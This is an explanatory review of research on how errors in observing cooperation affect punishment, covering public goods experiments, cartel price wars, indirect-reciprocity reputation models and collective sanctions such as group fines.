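To deter a selfish player, punishment has to take over 12 more from defectors than from cooperators on average. With three willing punishers, only the two-person rule meets this threshold. The individual rule takes too much from cooperators, who have a 49 percent chance of losing something in each round. The three-person rule lowers that chance to 0.8 percent, but leaves defectors unpunished almost half of the time because all three punishers must correctly see the defection. With only two willing punishers, the three-person rule never punishes anyone.

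The calculation assumes that the rule does not affect how many people are willing to punish. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expected that, if anything, players would punish more readily when their own mistakes were less likely to hurt a cooperator. With accurate information, players were much more willing to punish defectors under the collective rules than under the individual rule. But with errors, the estimated probability of punishing an apparent defector was 29 percentage points lower under the two-person rule than under the individual rule. It was also lower under the three-person rule, though not significantly.

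| Punishers required | Change in cooperation, accurate information | Change in cooperation, 20% errors | Change in earnings, accurate information | Change in earnings, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +42 points | +30 points | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| 2 | +71 points | −3 points | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | +77 points | +4 points | +16.9 | −1.3 |

The changes are relative to rounds without punishment, and those in cooperation are in percentage points. Requiring agreement worked very well when information was accurate but failed when it contained errors. The small changes in cooperation under the collective rules with errors are not significant, but the losses in earnings are significant under all three rules.

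Requiring agreement lowered the false-positive rate as intended, but the hit rate fell too far. Van Miltenburg and colleagues did not tell players about attempts to punish that fell short of the threshold, so a willing punisher may have seen defectors go free and concluded that nobody else cared. The evidence is also limited despite the number of participants, because only two sessions started with each rule under noise and the reshuffled groups within a session influenced one another. One unusual session could therefore have had a large effect.

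### Majority votes on a shared record

Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found a much better result for collective decisions. Their 480 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five, and contributed either all or none of 50 points. A contribution gave each member 15 points, so a player gained 35 by free-riding. As in their earlier experiment, everyone saw the same public record, which showed one contribution in ten as "no contribution".

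Under individual punishment, each member could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. Under majority voting, the target lost 60 points if at least three of the four others voted to punish, and all four then paid 5 each, however they had voted. In another condition, the computer randomly picked one of the four for each target, and that member's decision applied to all of them at the same total cost.

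| Who decides | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member separately | 23.33 | 18.78 | 53.72 | 50.92 |
| Majority vote | 36.75 | 27.58 | 65.18 | 57.97 |
| One random member | 27.57 | 21.03 | 49.61 | 45.93 |

Each member would earn 50 points if nobody contributed or punished, and 75 if everybody contributed and nobody punished. With errors, groups that voted earned about 7 points more per round than groups that punished individually (p = 0.003). Their contributions were also higher, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.055). But errors reduced the voting groups' gain over the 50-point baseline by almost half.

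With faulty records, voting left the fines on apparent defectors almost unchanged, at 8.6 points on average compared with 8.4 under individual punishment. Contributors with a correct record lost 0.2 points under voting and 2.1 under individual punishment. Voting lowered the false-positive rate by blocking members who punished contributors on purpose or in revenge, since they could rarely find two allies.

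A vote cannot correct a wrong record that every voter sees. Averaged over correct and wrong records, contributors lost 2.0 points under voting and 3.4 under individual punishment, not a significant difference. These averages imply that a contributor wrongly recorded as not contributing lost roughly 18 points in a round under voting and 15 under individual punishment, about twice the average loss among all players recorded as not contributing. This is probably because contributors were concentrated in groups that still enforced contributions, where an error brought the full penalty.

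Even 18 points is well below the 35 a player gained by free-riding, so the fines alone cannot explain why contributions were higher under voting. Perhaps players saw a majority decision as more legitimate. Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors who lost points under individual punishment became less likely to contribute in the next round, but they detected no such effect under voting or a single decision-maker.

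Several differences help reconcile the Sydney and Utrecht results. The Sydney groups stayed together, so a member who helped discipline a defector could benefit later. Their error rate was half that in Utrecht, and a defector's record was always correct. Three Sydney voters could therefore easily agree on a real defector, whereas three Utrecht punishers had to see the same thing independently. The Sydney rule also made members who voted against a punishment share its cost, while in Utrecht only the punishers paid. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is not clear which matters most.

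### Giving one person the power to punish

Letting one randomly chosen group member decide the punishment was the worst of the Sydney arrangements. Fines on both contributors and defectors were nearly twice as high as under individual punishment, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. With faulty records, average earnings fell to 45.93, below what players would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. A single member who held a grudge or trusted the record too much could impose the full 60 points.

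A non-contributing authority did better in one respect. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, placed 240 students in Bonn in fixed groups of five for 30 periods. Four members could each contribute up to 20 tokens to a common project. The fifth, the authority, could not contribute but received the same return from the project as the others. In some groups only the authority could punish, and in others only the four contributors could. Everyone saw the same contribution figures, which were accurate 100, 75 or 50 percent of the time.

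Fischer and colleagues kept the cost and effect of punishment the same in both arrangements. Each punishment point cost the authority 1 token and the target 3, and the other three contributors paid a third of a token each. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of giving one person the power to punish from the effects of elections, fixed rules or cheaper enforcement.

Peers at all three levels of accuracy tended to punish members who appeared to have given more than the punisher had. Authorities showed no significant tendency to punish people for giving more than the group's average. Authorities could not contribute, so a generous member could not make them look stingy, and contributors could not fine them in return.

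This did not lead to more cooperation. When accuracy was 100 or 50 percent, contributions and efficiency did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. At 75 percent, peers punished more than authorities in the first half of the experiment (p = 0.027), and peer groups contributed more in the second half (p = 0.046). The extra punishment offset this gain, so efficiency was about the same.

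At that level of accuracy, an authority reduced false positives but also put less pressure on defectors. Its punishment became less well targeted as errors increased, and at 50 percent accuracy it had no clear relation to the contributions the authority saw. A group with a single punisher depends entirely on that person's judgement and willingness to pay, while among peers one active member can make up for a passive one. With only eight groups in each condition, Fischer and colleagues could have missed moderate differences in either direction.

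### Letting the group choose its enforcer

Group members seem to trust fallible peers less than a fallible central authority. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) had groups of five students in Hangzhou try two ways of enforcing contributions of 20 points, then vote between them. Under peer punishment, a member could spend 1 point to take 4 from a target. Under the central authority, every recorded free-rider was automatically fined 16 points, and each member paid a fixed fee of 3 points per period.

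In the conditions with errors, 10 percent of reports were wrong, and a player could be misreported as either a contributor or a free-rider. The automatic fine still gave players an incentive to contribute, because free-riding gained a player 12 points but raised the expected fine by (0.9 − 0.1) × 16 = 12.8 points. Peers could decide whether to act on a doubtful report.

| Where errors occurred | Groups that chose the automatic fine |
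|---|---|
| Nowhere | About 50% |
| Only under peer punishment | Over 90% |
| Only under the automatic fine | About 30% |
| Under both | About 70% |

Errors reduced average earnings by about 20 percent under peer punishment and 12 percent under the automatic fine, which partly explains why players preferred the fine. But errors still affected votes after Markussen and colleagues controlled for what players had earned under each system. They suggest that people dislike accusing a neighbour who may be innocent and would rather leave unavoidable mistakes to an impersonal rule. That is plausible, but the votes could also reflect a simple dislike of uncertainty. Some players also held back from punishing on doubtful reports, which spares cooperators but lets defectors escape, while the automatic fine's hit rate stays at 90 percent.

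### Paying for better information

The quality of the information was fixed in all the arrangements so far, but Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2017), in *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, let players pay to improve it. Their 240 students in Hamburg played in fixed groups of four for 20 periods, with the same returns from contributing as in the Bonn experiment on punishment despite doubt. A player who paid nothing saw figures with 50 percent accuracy. One unit of information raised the accuracy to 75 percent, and two units raised it to 100 percent. Players had 22 tokens per period, and a unit cost 0.2 tokens in some groups and 1 token in others. They had to decide how much information to buy before anyone contributed.

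Players bought either no information or perfect information in 95 percent of cases. They bought 1.1 units on average at the low price and about half that at the high price. In a given period, 45 percent of those who had bought information punished somebody, compared with 14 percent of those who had not.

This is the best evidence on why people punish despite doubt. Many people who want to punish appear to prefer knowing the facts, but will punish without them if they cannot find out. If they did not care whom they punished, they would have no reason to pay for accuracy. The players who chose to remain uninformed were probably less eager to punish in the first place, so the gap between 45 and 14 percent does not show that information itself makes people punish more.

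Groups contributed an average of 15.0 tokens when information was cheap and 11.0 when it was expensive. They also kept significantly more of the possible gains when it was cheap. The Bonn groups that had 50 percent accuracy and no chance to improve it contributed 11.3. Nicklisch and colleagues had no group without the option to buy information, so this comparison is across cities and designs, but it suggests that expensive information may be little better than none.

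Accurate information raises the hit rate and lowers the false-positive rate for members who buy it, and none of the voting rules can guarantee both. But too few members may buy it, because those who buy it and then punish bear both costs, while everyone benefits from the discipline. When information is expensive, most members stay uninformed and rarely punish, so more defectors escape punishment.

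Before deciding what to contribute, players in some groups could see how much information the others had bought. They contributed more when the others had bought more, perhaps because they took the purchases as a warning. But players did not buy significantly more information when their purchases were public.

People with accurate information may still punish contributors deliberately. In Hamburg, players who had paid a high price for information punished generous members more than players who had paid a lower price did. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that a high price either deters people who are only mildly inclined to punish from buying, or commits buyers to using the information.

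Page, Putterman and Garcia (2008), in *Getting Punishment Right*, found that charging for information can instead reduce the share of punishment that falls on high contributors. Their players, also in groups of four, had to pay 1 experimental dollar out of an endowment of 10 to see what each of the others had contributed. Only those who paid could punish, and they could then take up to 10 dollars from the others at no further cost. The charge did not significantly change how often people punished. High contributors bought the information more often than low contributors, who were responsible for most of the misdirected punishment. In Hamburg, players who refused to pay could still punish, so the charge did not stop anyone from punishing.

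## Errors in lasting relationships and in reputations

In the Sydney experiment with faulty records and strong punishment, even the most cooperative groups kept punishing a little. The same pattern appears in game theorists' models of long relationships under imperfect public monitoring, where players cannot see one another's actions. They see only a common signal, such as a price or the success of a project, which depends partly on their actions and partly on luck. If the threat of punishment works, everyone cooperates, so every bad signal is due to bad luck and every punishment falls on people who cooperated. The players may know this, but if they stopped punishing after bad signals, defectors would also go unpunished, and players would gain by defecting.

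### Price wars that nobody provoked

The best-known example is a cartel, where firms cooperate by limiting output to keep the price high, at the customers' expense. Each firm could earn more by secretly selling extra. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output or the state of demand. A low price may therefore mean that a rival has sold too much, or only that demand has fallen.

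The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without a cartel, keep it there for a fixed number of periods, and then cut it again. A firm that sells extra earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the increase in the probability of a price war times the firm's loss from the war. So no firm sells more than its share, and every price war begins with a fall in demand.

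Green and Porter stress that the firms can work this out for themselves, and so never suspect one another. They still have price wars. During a price war, no firm can gain by cutting its output alone, because its output is already the most profitable given what the others produce. And if firms ignored low prices, they would all sell extra, because doing so would carry no risk.

In this model, price wars are a recurring cost of running a successful cartel. Economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down or that its members were attacking a newcomer. Green and Porter give an example with numbers close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Firms see the price once a week, and in a normal week it has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the level that triggers a price war. A price war therefore starts after 40 normal weeks on average and lasts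 ten weeks, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them cheated.

The railroad data fit the model, but they cannot show that nobody cheated, because a cartel with occasional cheats would also have price wars. The model also has a weakness, because when the price falls, all the firms would be better off if they agreed to skip the price war. If they expect to meet and forgive each other, the threat of a price war would no longer deter cheating.

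### What an imperfect signal costs

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied the same problem in a partnership. Let f be the probability of a bad signal when everyone cooperates, and h the probability when one player defects. The ratio ℓ = h/f is how much likelier a bad signal is after a defection. If g is the gain from defecting, the best average payoff that players can reach in a symmetric equilibrium is

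cooperation payoff − g/(ℓ − 1)

The loss, g/(ℓ − 1), equals the smallest loss from wrongful fines in the one-shot game and arises in the same way. Here, though, it takes the form of reduced cooperation, because a bad signal sets off a punishment that lowers everyone's future earnings.

The formula assumes that players react only to the public signal and that everyone faces the same future after it. If a signal pointed to one member, the group could make that member compensate the others, and the group would lose less in total. Players must also care enough about the future for the loss of cooperation to outweigh g. Once they do, more patience does not raise the payoff the formula gives. If that payoff is lower than what players would earn without cooperating, they cannot sustain cooperation in this way.

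In the earlier five-player game, full cooperation pays each player 10, and withholding raises a player's payoff by 14. If players cannot see contributions or current earnings, they must rely on whether a project met its target. Suppose it misses the target 20 percent of the time when all five contribute and 70 percent of the time when one withholds. Then ℓ is 70/20 = 3.5, the loss is 14/(3.5 − 1) = 5.6, and each player keeps 4.4 of the 10.

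If the players punish each miss by all ceasing to contribute for a while, and they hardly discount the future, the punishment must last seven rounds, because six would not deter a defector. A miss comes after five rounds of cooperation on average. The group therefore cooperates in five rounds out of twelve, and each player earns about 4.2 on average, slightly below the theoretical best because the punishment has to last a whole number of rounds.

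A group can waste less by waiting for more evidence. Suppose the reports arrive in pairs, and the group punishes only if both show a miss. When everyone contributes, one pair in 25 shows two misses. The punishment now has to last about 19 rounds, but it is rare enough that each player keeps 7.2. Pearce and colleagues point out that faster reporting has the same effect as greater patience under perfect monitoring. Faster reporting can do harm when monitoring is imperfect, because the group then has to judge each signal alone.

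### How a cooperator gets a bad reputation

In a large population, where people seldom meet the same partner twice, an error can affect how a person's later partners treat them. Theorists call cooperation based on reputation indirect reciprocity. In the usual model, two randomly chosen players meet, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can refuse to help, or can help at a cost c and give the recipient a larger benefit b. The rest of the population then gives the donor a good or a bad reputation, which later donors use to decide whether to help that player. A social norm consists of an action rule for donors and an assessment rule for the people who judge them.

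The simplest assessment rule, image scoring, gives donors a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, whoever the recipient was. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports that later theorists found cooperation under this rule is not stable when donors sometimes fail to give help they intended. Suppose Anna means to help a neighbour but her car breaks down. She gets a bad reputation, so Ben refuses to help her. His refusal gives him a bad reputation too, and Carla then refuses to help him, so one accident can spoil the reputations of a chain of people who followed the rule.

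More successful norms take the recipient's reputation into account. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what eight of these norms, the "leading eight", have in common. Good donors help good recipients and keep their reputation by doing so, while anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient without penalty, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. Ben would therefore keep his good reputation, and Anna could win hers back.

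People seem to judge one another in roughly this way, though less harshly. In the experiment behind *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025), reputations had three levels. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing a recipient with a bad reputation left it unchanged. On such a scale, a single error does less damage than on one with only two levels.

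Even under the better norms, the population gives a donor the opposite of the reputation they earned with probability μ, because of a misreading or a false rumour. When everyone follows the norm, every bad reputation is a mistake, just as every price war in the cartel starts without anyone cheating. The bad reputation lasts until the player's next turn as donor, so the player is a recipient with an undeserved bad reputation once on average.

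### Refusing help or punishing

Under a refusal norm, a player with a bad reputation goes without the benefit b, and the donor keeps c. Under a punishment norm, the player also goes without b, and the donor gives up γ to reduce the player's payoff by β. A good reputation is therefore worth b under refusal and b + β under punishment.

A donor who helps a good recipient gets a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, and a donor who refuses gets one with probability μ. The difference, q = 1 − 2μ, measures how well the population tells good from bad, and it equals the gap between the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Refusal keeps donors helping if

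qb > c

and punishment does so if

q(b + β) > c

Donors must also be willing to punish even at a loss to themselves, which requires q(b + β) > γ. They are willing because, under this norm, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient but doesn't punish them gets a bad reputation.

Punishment can therefore support cooperation when reputations are too unreliable for refusal to work. But it also costs more. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, the average payoffs are:

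With refusal: (1 − μ)(b − c)

With punishment: (1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(β + γ)

The extra loss in the second line comes entirely from punishing people who followed the norm.

In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) checked all 576 combinations of 64 assessment rules and nine action rules. Among those that produce cooperation, only refusal norms and punishment norms were stable. Whenever refusal was stable, it gave the higher payoff. In their numerical example, b = 2, c = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, so a population without errors would earn 1 and a population in which nobody helps earns 0.

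| Error rate μ | q | Payoff with refusal | Payoff with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 26% | 0.48 | not stable | 0.09 |
| 36% | 0.28 | not stable | −0.26 |

Punishment is the best arrangement only when q lies between 3/7 and 1/2, that is, when the error rate μ is between 25 and about 29 percent. In that range, players earn less than an eighth of what they could earn without errors. At higher error rates, cooperation with punishment remains stable until μ reaches 37.5 percent, but everyone would be better off if nobody helped or punished. If β rises to 2.5, punishment is not the best arrangement at any error rate.

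The range can be wider. By the same formulas, if help is worth only 1.2 to the recipient and punishment is mild and takes little from the punisher (β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1), punishment is the best arrangement at error rates from about 8 to 21 percent. Refusing help is a weak threat there because help is worth little more to the recipient than the helper gives up to provide it. Punishment is usually wasteful in this model, as Ohtsuki and colleagues conclude, but the size of the exception depends heavily on how much the punisher gives up and how much help is worth.

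An inefficient norm can also persist for a long time, since no single player gains by abandoning it. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups with different norms and let people move to the group with the higher payoff, the efficient norm quickly took over. They also cite an experiment in which players punished less after a public goods game if they could later help or refuse to help one another. But players can only use refusal this way if they can withhold a benefit from one person. In a public goods game without such a later stage, a member who stops contributing hurts everyone, so fines are more useful than this model implies.

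### When defectors pass as cooperators

Ohtsuki and colleagues assume that a good act is as likely to earn a bad reputation as a bad act is to earn a good one. In practice, defectors try to hide what they did, while cooperators want people to notice. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, therefore adds a second error to the model. Observers see a defection correctly only with probability ξ and otherwise mistake it for help. They never mistake help for defection, though the general error μ can still give a helper a bad reputation. The conditions become

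With refusal: qξb > c

With punishment: qξ(b + β) > c

Punishers must again be willing to pay the fee, so q(b + β) must exceed γ. Under the best norm of each type, the payoffs are the same as before. They depend on μ but not on ξ, because overlooked defections give nobody a bad reputation when everyone follows the norm.

This makes a large difference. With the same values (b = 2, c = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.5), if observers miss 70 percent of defections but make other errors only 1 percent of the time, a defector gets a bad reputation about 30 percent of the time and a cooperator 1 percent of the time. Refusal is then too weak to sustain cooperation, but punishment sustains it, and players earn 0.97 out of a possible 1.

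If errors are instead symmetric and occur 35.3 percent of the time, defectors get a bad reputation 64.7 percent of the time and cooperators 35.3 percent. The gap is still 29.4 percentage points, so punishment deters defection equally well. But the average payoff is −0.24, because over a third of the population has a bad reputation at any time. A large enough fine can make up for a low hit rate, but a large fine does great harm when the false-positive rate is high.

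Murase adds that a society may create this asymmetry on purpose by treating doubtful cases as good and punishing proven ones severely. The two papers are compatible because Ohtsuki and colleagues' result is the special case in which observers detect every defection (ξ = 1), where Murase obtains the same narrow range. Which model is more useful depends on whether real errors mostly protect defectors or mostly harm cooperators, and the errors in the Sydney records harmed only cooperators.

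### Five kinds of faulty information

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) extends the comparison to five faults, one of which is harmless. If observers see only some of a donor's actions and leave the reputation unchanged after the rest, the conditions for cooperation stay the same. When they see one action in ten, a defector is a tenth as likely to get a bad reputation but keeps it ten times longer, and the two effects cancel. Punishment is then unnecessary. This holds only if players stay in the population long enough for the longer-lasting reputation to matter.

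The other four faults make cooperation harder:

- Reputation fading: the recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown to everyone.
- Perception error: observers mistake a defection for help.
- Assessment error: the population assigns the wrong reputation, as in the 2009 model.
- Implementation error: a donor tries to help but fails, and observers see a refusal.

Let q now be the accuracy under each fault. For assessment errors it is 1 − 2μ, as before. For the other three it is the probability that a reputation is known, that observers recognise a defection, or that intended help succeeds. Under all four faults, refusal sustains cooperation only if qb > c. If punishing costs less than helping, punishment sustains cooperation when q(b + β) > c, except under implementation errors, where the weaker condition qb + β > c is enough.

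The hit rate in the table is the probability that a defector faces refusal or punishment the next time it is a recipient. The false-positive rate is the same probability for a player who meant to help. The payoffs come from Kim and Murase's formulas, with the same values of b, c, β and γ as before.

| Fault | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Refusal, q = 0.8 | Punishment, q = 0.8 | Punishment, q = 0.4 |
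|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation fading | q | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perception error | q | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Assessment error | (1 + q)/2 | (1 − q)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Implementation error | 1 | 1 − q | 0.67 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

At q = 0.4, refusal no longer sustains cooperation under any of these faults, so without punishment players earn 0. Punishment restores full cooperation with no loss of payoff under fading and perception errors, but under the other two faults it leaves players worse off than if nobody cooperated. The hit rate exceeds the false-positive rate by q in every row, so the difference in payoffs comes from how often people who meant to help get a bad reputation.

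The only effect of fading and perception errors is to let defectors escape punishment. Kim and Murase also assume that all other errors are vanishingly rare, so in a cooperative population almost nobody has a bad reputation and there is almost no punishment. Under fading, this requires donors to help recipients whose reputation is unknown, which Kim and Murase compare to the legal principle "innocent until proven guilty". If false accusations occur, each one again lowers the total payoff by b − c + β + γ, or 3.5 in this example.

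Implementation errors do the most damage because every accident looks like a real defection. With accurate observers and β = 2, punishment is stable however often intended help fails, but it beats a population without cooperation only if q is above 0.71, where refusal already works and pays more. The average payoff with punishment is

[q(b − c) − (1 − q)(β + γ)]/(2 − q)

Kim and Murase classify punishment as ineffective against these errors, but the formula implies that milder punishment can work. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, a population in which 45 percent of attempts to help succeed can sustain cooperation through punishment but not through refusal. Players then earn about 0.15, a small gain that harsher punishment would eliminate.

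In all of these models, everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. If opinions are private, a donor may refuse to help someone who seems bad to the donor but good to an observer, who then judges the donor to be bad. One mistake can therefore lead to others, even under a norm that allows justified refusal. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight fail to evolve under these conditions. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations, private errors could also destroy cooperation, but it survived if people gossiped often enough to restore agreement.

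## Sanctions that fall on a whole group

When a teacher keeps in a whole class because of one broken window, the pupils who behaved lose the same half hour as the culprit. This punishment may still deter a pupil from throwing a stone, because the throw may greatly increase that pupil's own punishment even if the teacher always treats everyone alike. The earlier condition seems to imply otherwise, since cooperators and defectors in the class are punished equally often, but a pupil deciding whether to throw has no reason to compare their own punishment with a classmate's.

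Suppose every member of a group pays the same fine, and let F(k) be the amount each expects to pay when k members contribute. If k others contribute, a player who joins them raises the number to k + 1, so contributing pays when

F(k) − F(k + 1) > g

If all the others cooperate, this becomes

F(n − 1) − F(n) > g

The condition is still (h − f)β > g, but h and f are now one player's chances of a fine when the others' choices stay the same. In the five-player game, g is 14. The table shows how much contributing reduces a player's own expected fine.

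| Fine on every member | 0 others contribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 if anyone withholds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 if fewer than three contribute | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 for each member who withholds | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A fixed fine makes everyone poorer and gives nobody a reason to contribute. Fining one random member of a group of five 20 in every round is no better, because each player loses 4 on average whatever they do. A lottery can deter misconduct, though, if the group can avoid it by behaving well. Roman commanders who executed one soldier in ten chose the victims by lot, but only after the unit had mutinied or fled. Fining one random member 100 whenever anyone withholds gives players who care only about average earnings the same incentive as fining all five members 20 each.

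If the authority fines everyone 20 whenever anyone withholds, full cooperation is stable, and each player keeps the full gain of 10 because no one is fined. But universal withholding is also stable, since a lone contributor would lose another 14 and still pay the fine. This is a coordination game, in which a player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. If one player always withholds, the others have no reason to contribute.

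A more lenient target avoids that problem, but if three contributions are enough, three players can contribute while two free-ride. The contributors end the round with −2 and the free-riders with 18, and the rule does not determine who contributes. The fine of 15 per missing contribution makes contributing the better choice in every column, and the authority only needs to know how many players withheld, not which ones. But if nobody contributes, each member loses 75.

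### How many must already cooperate

Chen, Sasaki and Perc (2015) built an evolutionary model of the second of these rules in *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment*. They took the idea from a Chinese nature reserve, where staff who detect illegal activity on a plot fine every household in the group responsible for that plot. In the model, an authority checks each group with probability p and fines every member d if it finds at least one defector.

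A player's contribution prevents the fine only if all the others in the group cooperate. In a large, well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the chance of this is xⁿ⁻¹. Without any punishment by peers, the replicator dynamics are therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[pd·xⁿ⁻¹ − g]

Full cooperation is stable if pd > g, as Chen and colleagues report, and full defection is always stable. The tipping point between them is

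x* = (g/pd)^(1/(n − 1))

In the five-player game with certain detection, a collective fine of 20 works only if more than 91 percent of the population already cooperates. Raising the fine to 100 lowers this threshold to 61 percent. In groups of 20 with the same contribution and multiplier, the threshold is about 91 percent even with a fine of 100, because a larger group is much less likely to consist entirely of cooperators. In groups of five, an error-free fine on defectors alone would work at any initial level of cooperation if it exceeded 14.

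Cooperation gets started more easily under a collective fine if cooperators also punish defectors within their group. In Chen and colleagues' model, each cooperator responds to a collective fine with probability q by taking β from every defector in the group, and loses α for each defector punished. In their main example, cooperators take over if their initial share is above 44 percent in groups of four, 53 percent in groups of six or 37 percent in groups of 20. Without peer punishment, the same collective fine could not sustain cooperation in groups of six or 20.

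Medium-sized groups do worst because the collective fine is most effective in small groups, while defectors in large groups face more potential punishers. A field study had found instead that medium-sized groups protected the reserve best. Chen and colleagues conclude that group size and peer enforcement cannot explain that result in the way the field researchers had supposed. Their conclusion assumes that a cooperator in a group of 20 is as likely to identify and punish each defector as a cooperator in a group of four. If neighbours know less about one another in larger groups, those groups could lose their advantage.

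### A penalty that shrinks with each cooperator

A penalty can also shrink gradually as cooperation rises. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, studied such a penalty in the snowdrift game. The game is named after drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, who all get the benefit b of going home if at least one of them clears it. The k cooperators share the cost c of clearing it, so each bears c/k.

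This game needs less enforcement than the public goods game. If nobody else cooperates, a player earns b − c by cooperating and nothing by refusing, so cooperators never die out. But if somebody else is digging, a driver does better by staying in the car. Without a penalty, the population therefore settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Gao and colleagues then take the following amount from every player, whether or not they cooperated:

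p[1 − 1/(n − k + 1)]

Here p sets the severity of the penalty and is not a probability. When everyone cooperates (k = n), the penalty is zero. One defector raises it to p/2, and if nobody cooperates it reaches pn/(n + 1).

When all the others cooperate, a player who defects saves c/n and raises their own penalty by p/2. Full cooperation is therefore stable if p/2 > c/n. Multiplying by two and dividing by b gives the condition in the paper, p/b > 2c/(nb). The benefit b does not affect whether the condition holds, because everyone receives it even if one player stops digging.

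Even when this condition holds, the population may never reach full cooperation. The first defector adds p/2 to the penalty, the second adds p/6 and the third p/12. When many players defect, one more cooperator therefore hardly lowers the penalty. The payoffs give the following results for b = 10 and c = 2:

| Group size | Severity p | Starting share needed for full cooperation | Share of cooperators otherwise |
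|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Impossible | 46% |
| 5 | 1 | Above 94% | 49% |
| 5 | 5 | Any | – |
| 20 | 0 | Impossible | 13% |
| 20 | 1 | Above 87% | 13% |
| 20 | 5 | Above 71% | 13% |

In groups of five, the mild penalty raises cooperation only from 46 to 49 percent unless nearly everyone cooperates at the start. The severe penalty leads to full cooperation whenever some players cooperate at the start. In groups of 20, full cooperation is easier to maintain, because each player's share of the cost is only 0.1 while a lone defector still adds p/2 to the penalty. But it is harder to reach, because a typical group contains several defectors and no single player can change the penalty much.

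Gao and colleagues also conclude that collective punishment works better than collective reward. The reward has to exceed (n − 1)c to make full cooperation stable. With these values and five players, it must be above 8, while the penalty only has to be above 0.8. This compares two particular schedules and does not show that penalties are better in general. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff never changes which strategy spreads, so a reward of p/(n − k + 1) would have the same effect as their penalty.

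The model is meant for organisms that cannot tell who cooperated. Gao and colleagues give the example of fig trees, which may be unable to distinguish wasps that pollinate from wasps that only lay eggs. A tree can still drop whole figs, which kills the offspring of both kinds.

### Committing to the penalty in advance

Human groups can often measure their total output more accurately than each person's share of the work. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proposed using total output to stop free-riding in teams. Suppose an outsider keeps the whole pot in the five-player game whenever it falls short of the 150 that full cooperation produces. If four players contribute, the fifth earns 10 by contributing and nothing by withholding, so full cooperation is stable without any further fine.

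The outsider matters because the team would not carry out the threat itself. If one player withholds, the pot still contains 120, and all five are better off sharing it than throwing it away. Players who foresee this will not fear the penalty. Without an outsider, a team can solve the problem only if it can commit in advance to carrying out the penalty.

Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this on 340 participants at the University of Essex, who played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, players received 30 tokens and could contribute either 20 or nothing. Each contribution paid every group member 10 tokens, so a player earned 10 more by not contributing. Everyone earned 50 if all contributed and 30 if nobody did. Players saw the correct total, but the report of each individual's choice was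 wrong 40 percent of the time.

In one condition, members chose before contributing whether they wanted a collective penalty. The computer then applied one randomly selected member's choice, and everyone learned the outcome. If the penalty was in force and anyone withheld, all four members lost 20 tokens. In another condition, players decided on the same penalty only after seeing the total, and in a third, they could pay 5 tokens to take 15 from an individual. The averages below are for the last ten rounds and are derived from the paper's regressions.

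| Punishment available | Share who contributed | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 36.8 |
| Individual, decided afterwards | 29% | 33.5 |
| Individual, committed in advance | 50% | 35.1 |
| Collective, decided afterwards | 30% | 33.7 |
| Collective, committed in advance | 62% | 40.0 |

Collective punishment raised contributions only when groups could commit to it, which is consistent with Holmström's argument. Individual punishment was unlikely to work with such poor information. Even if all three of the others punished every apparent free-rider, withholding would raise a player's expected fines by only (0.6 − 0.4) × 45 = 9 tokens, less than the 10 tokens the player gained by withholding. When punishment was made harsher, so that spending 5 tokens took away 30, contributions rose somewhat, but earnings fell to about half of what groups earned without punishment. Harsh punishment had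 worked much better in the Sydney experiment, where only one contribution in ten was misreported.

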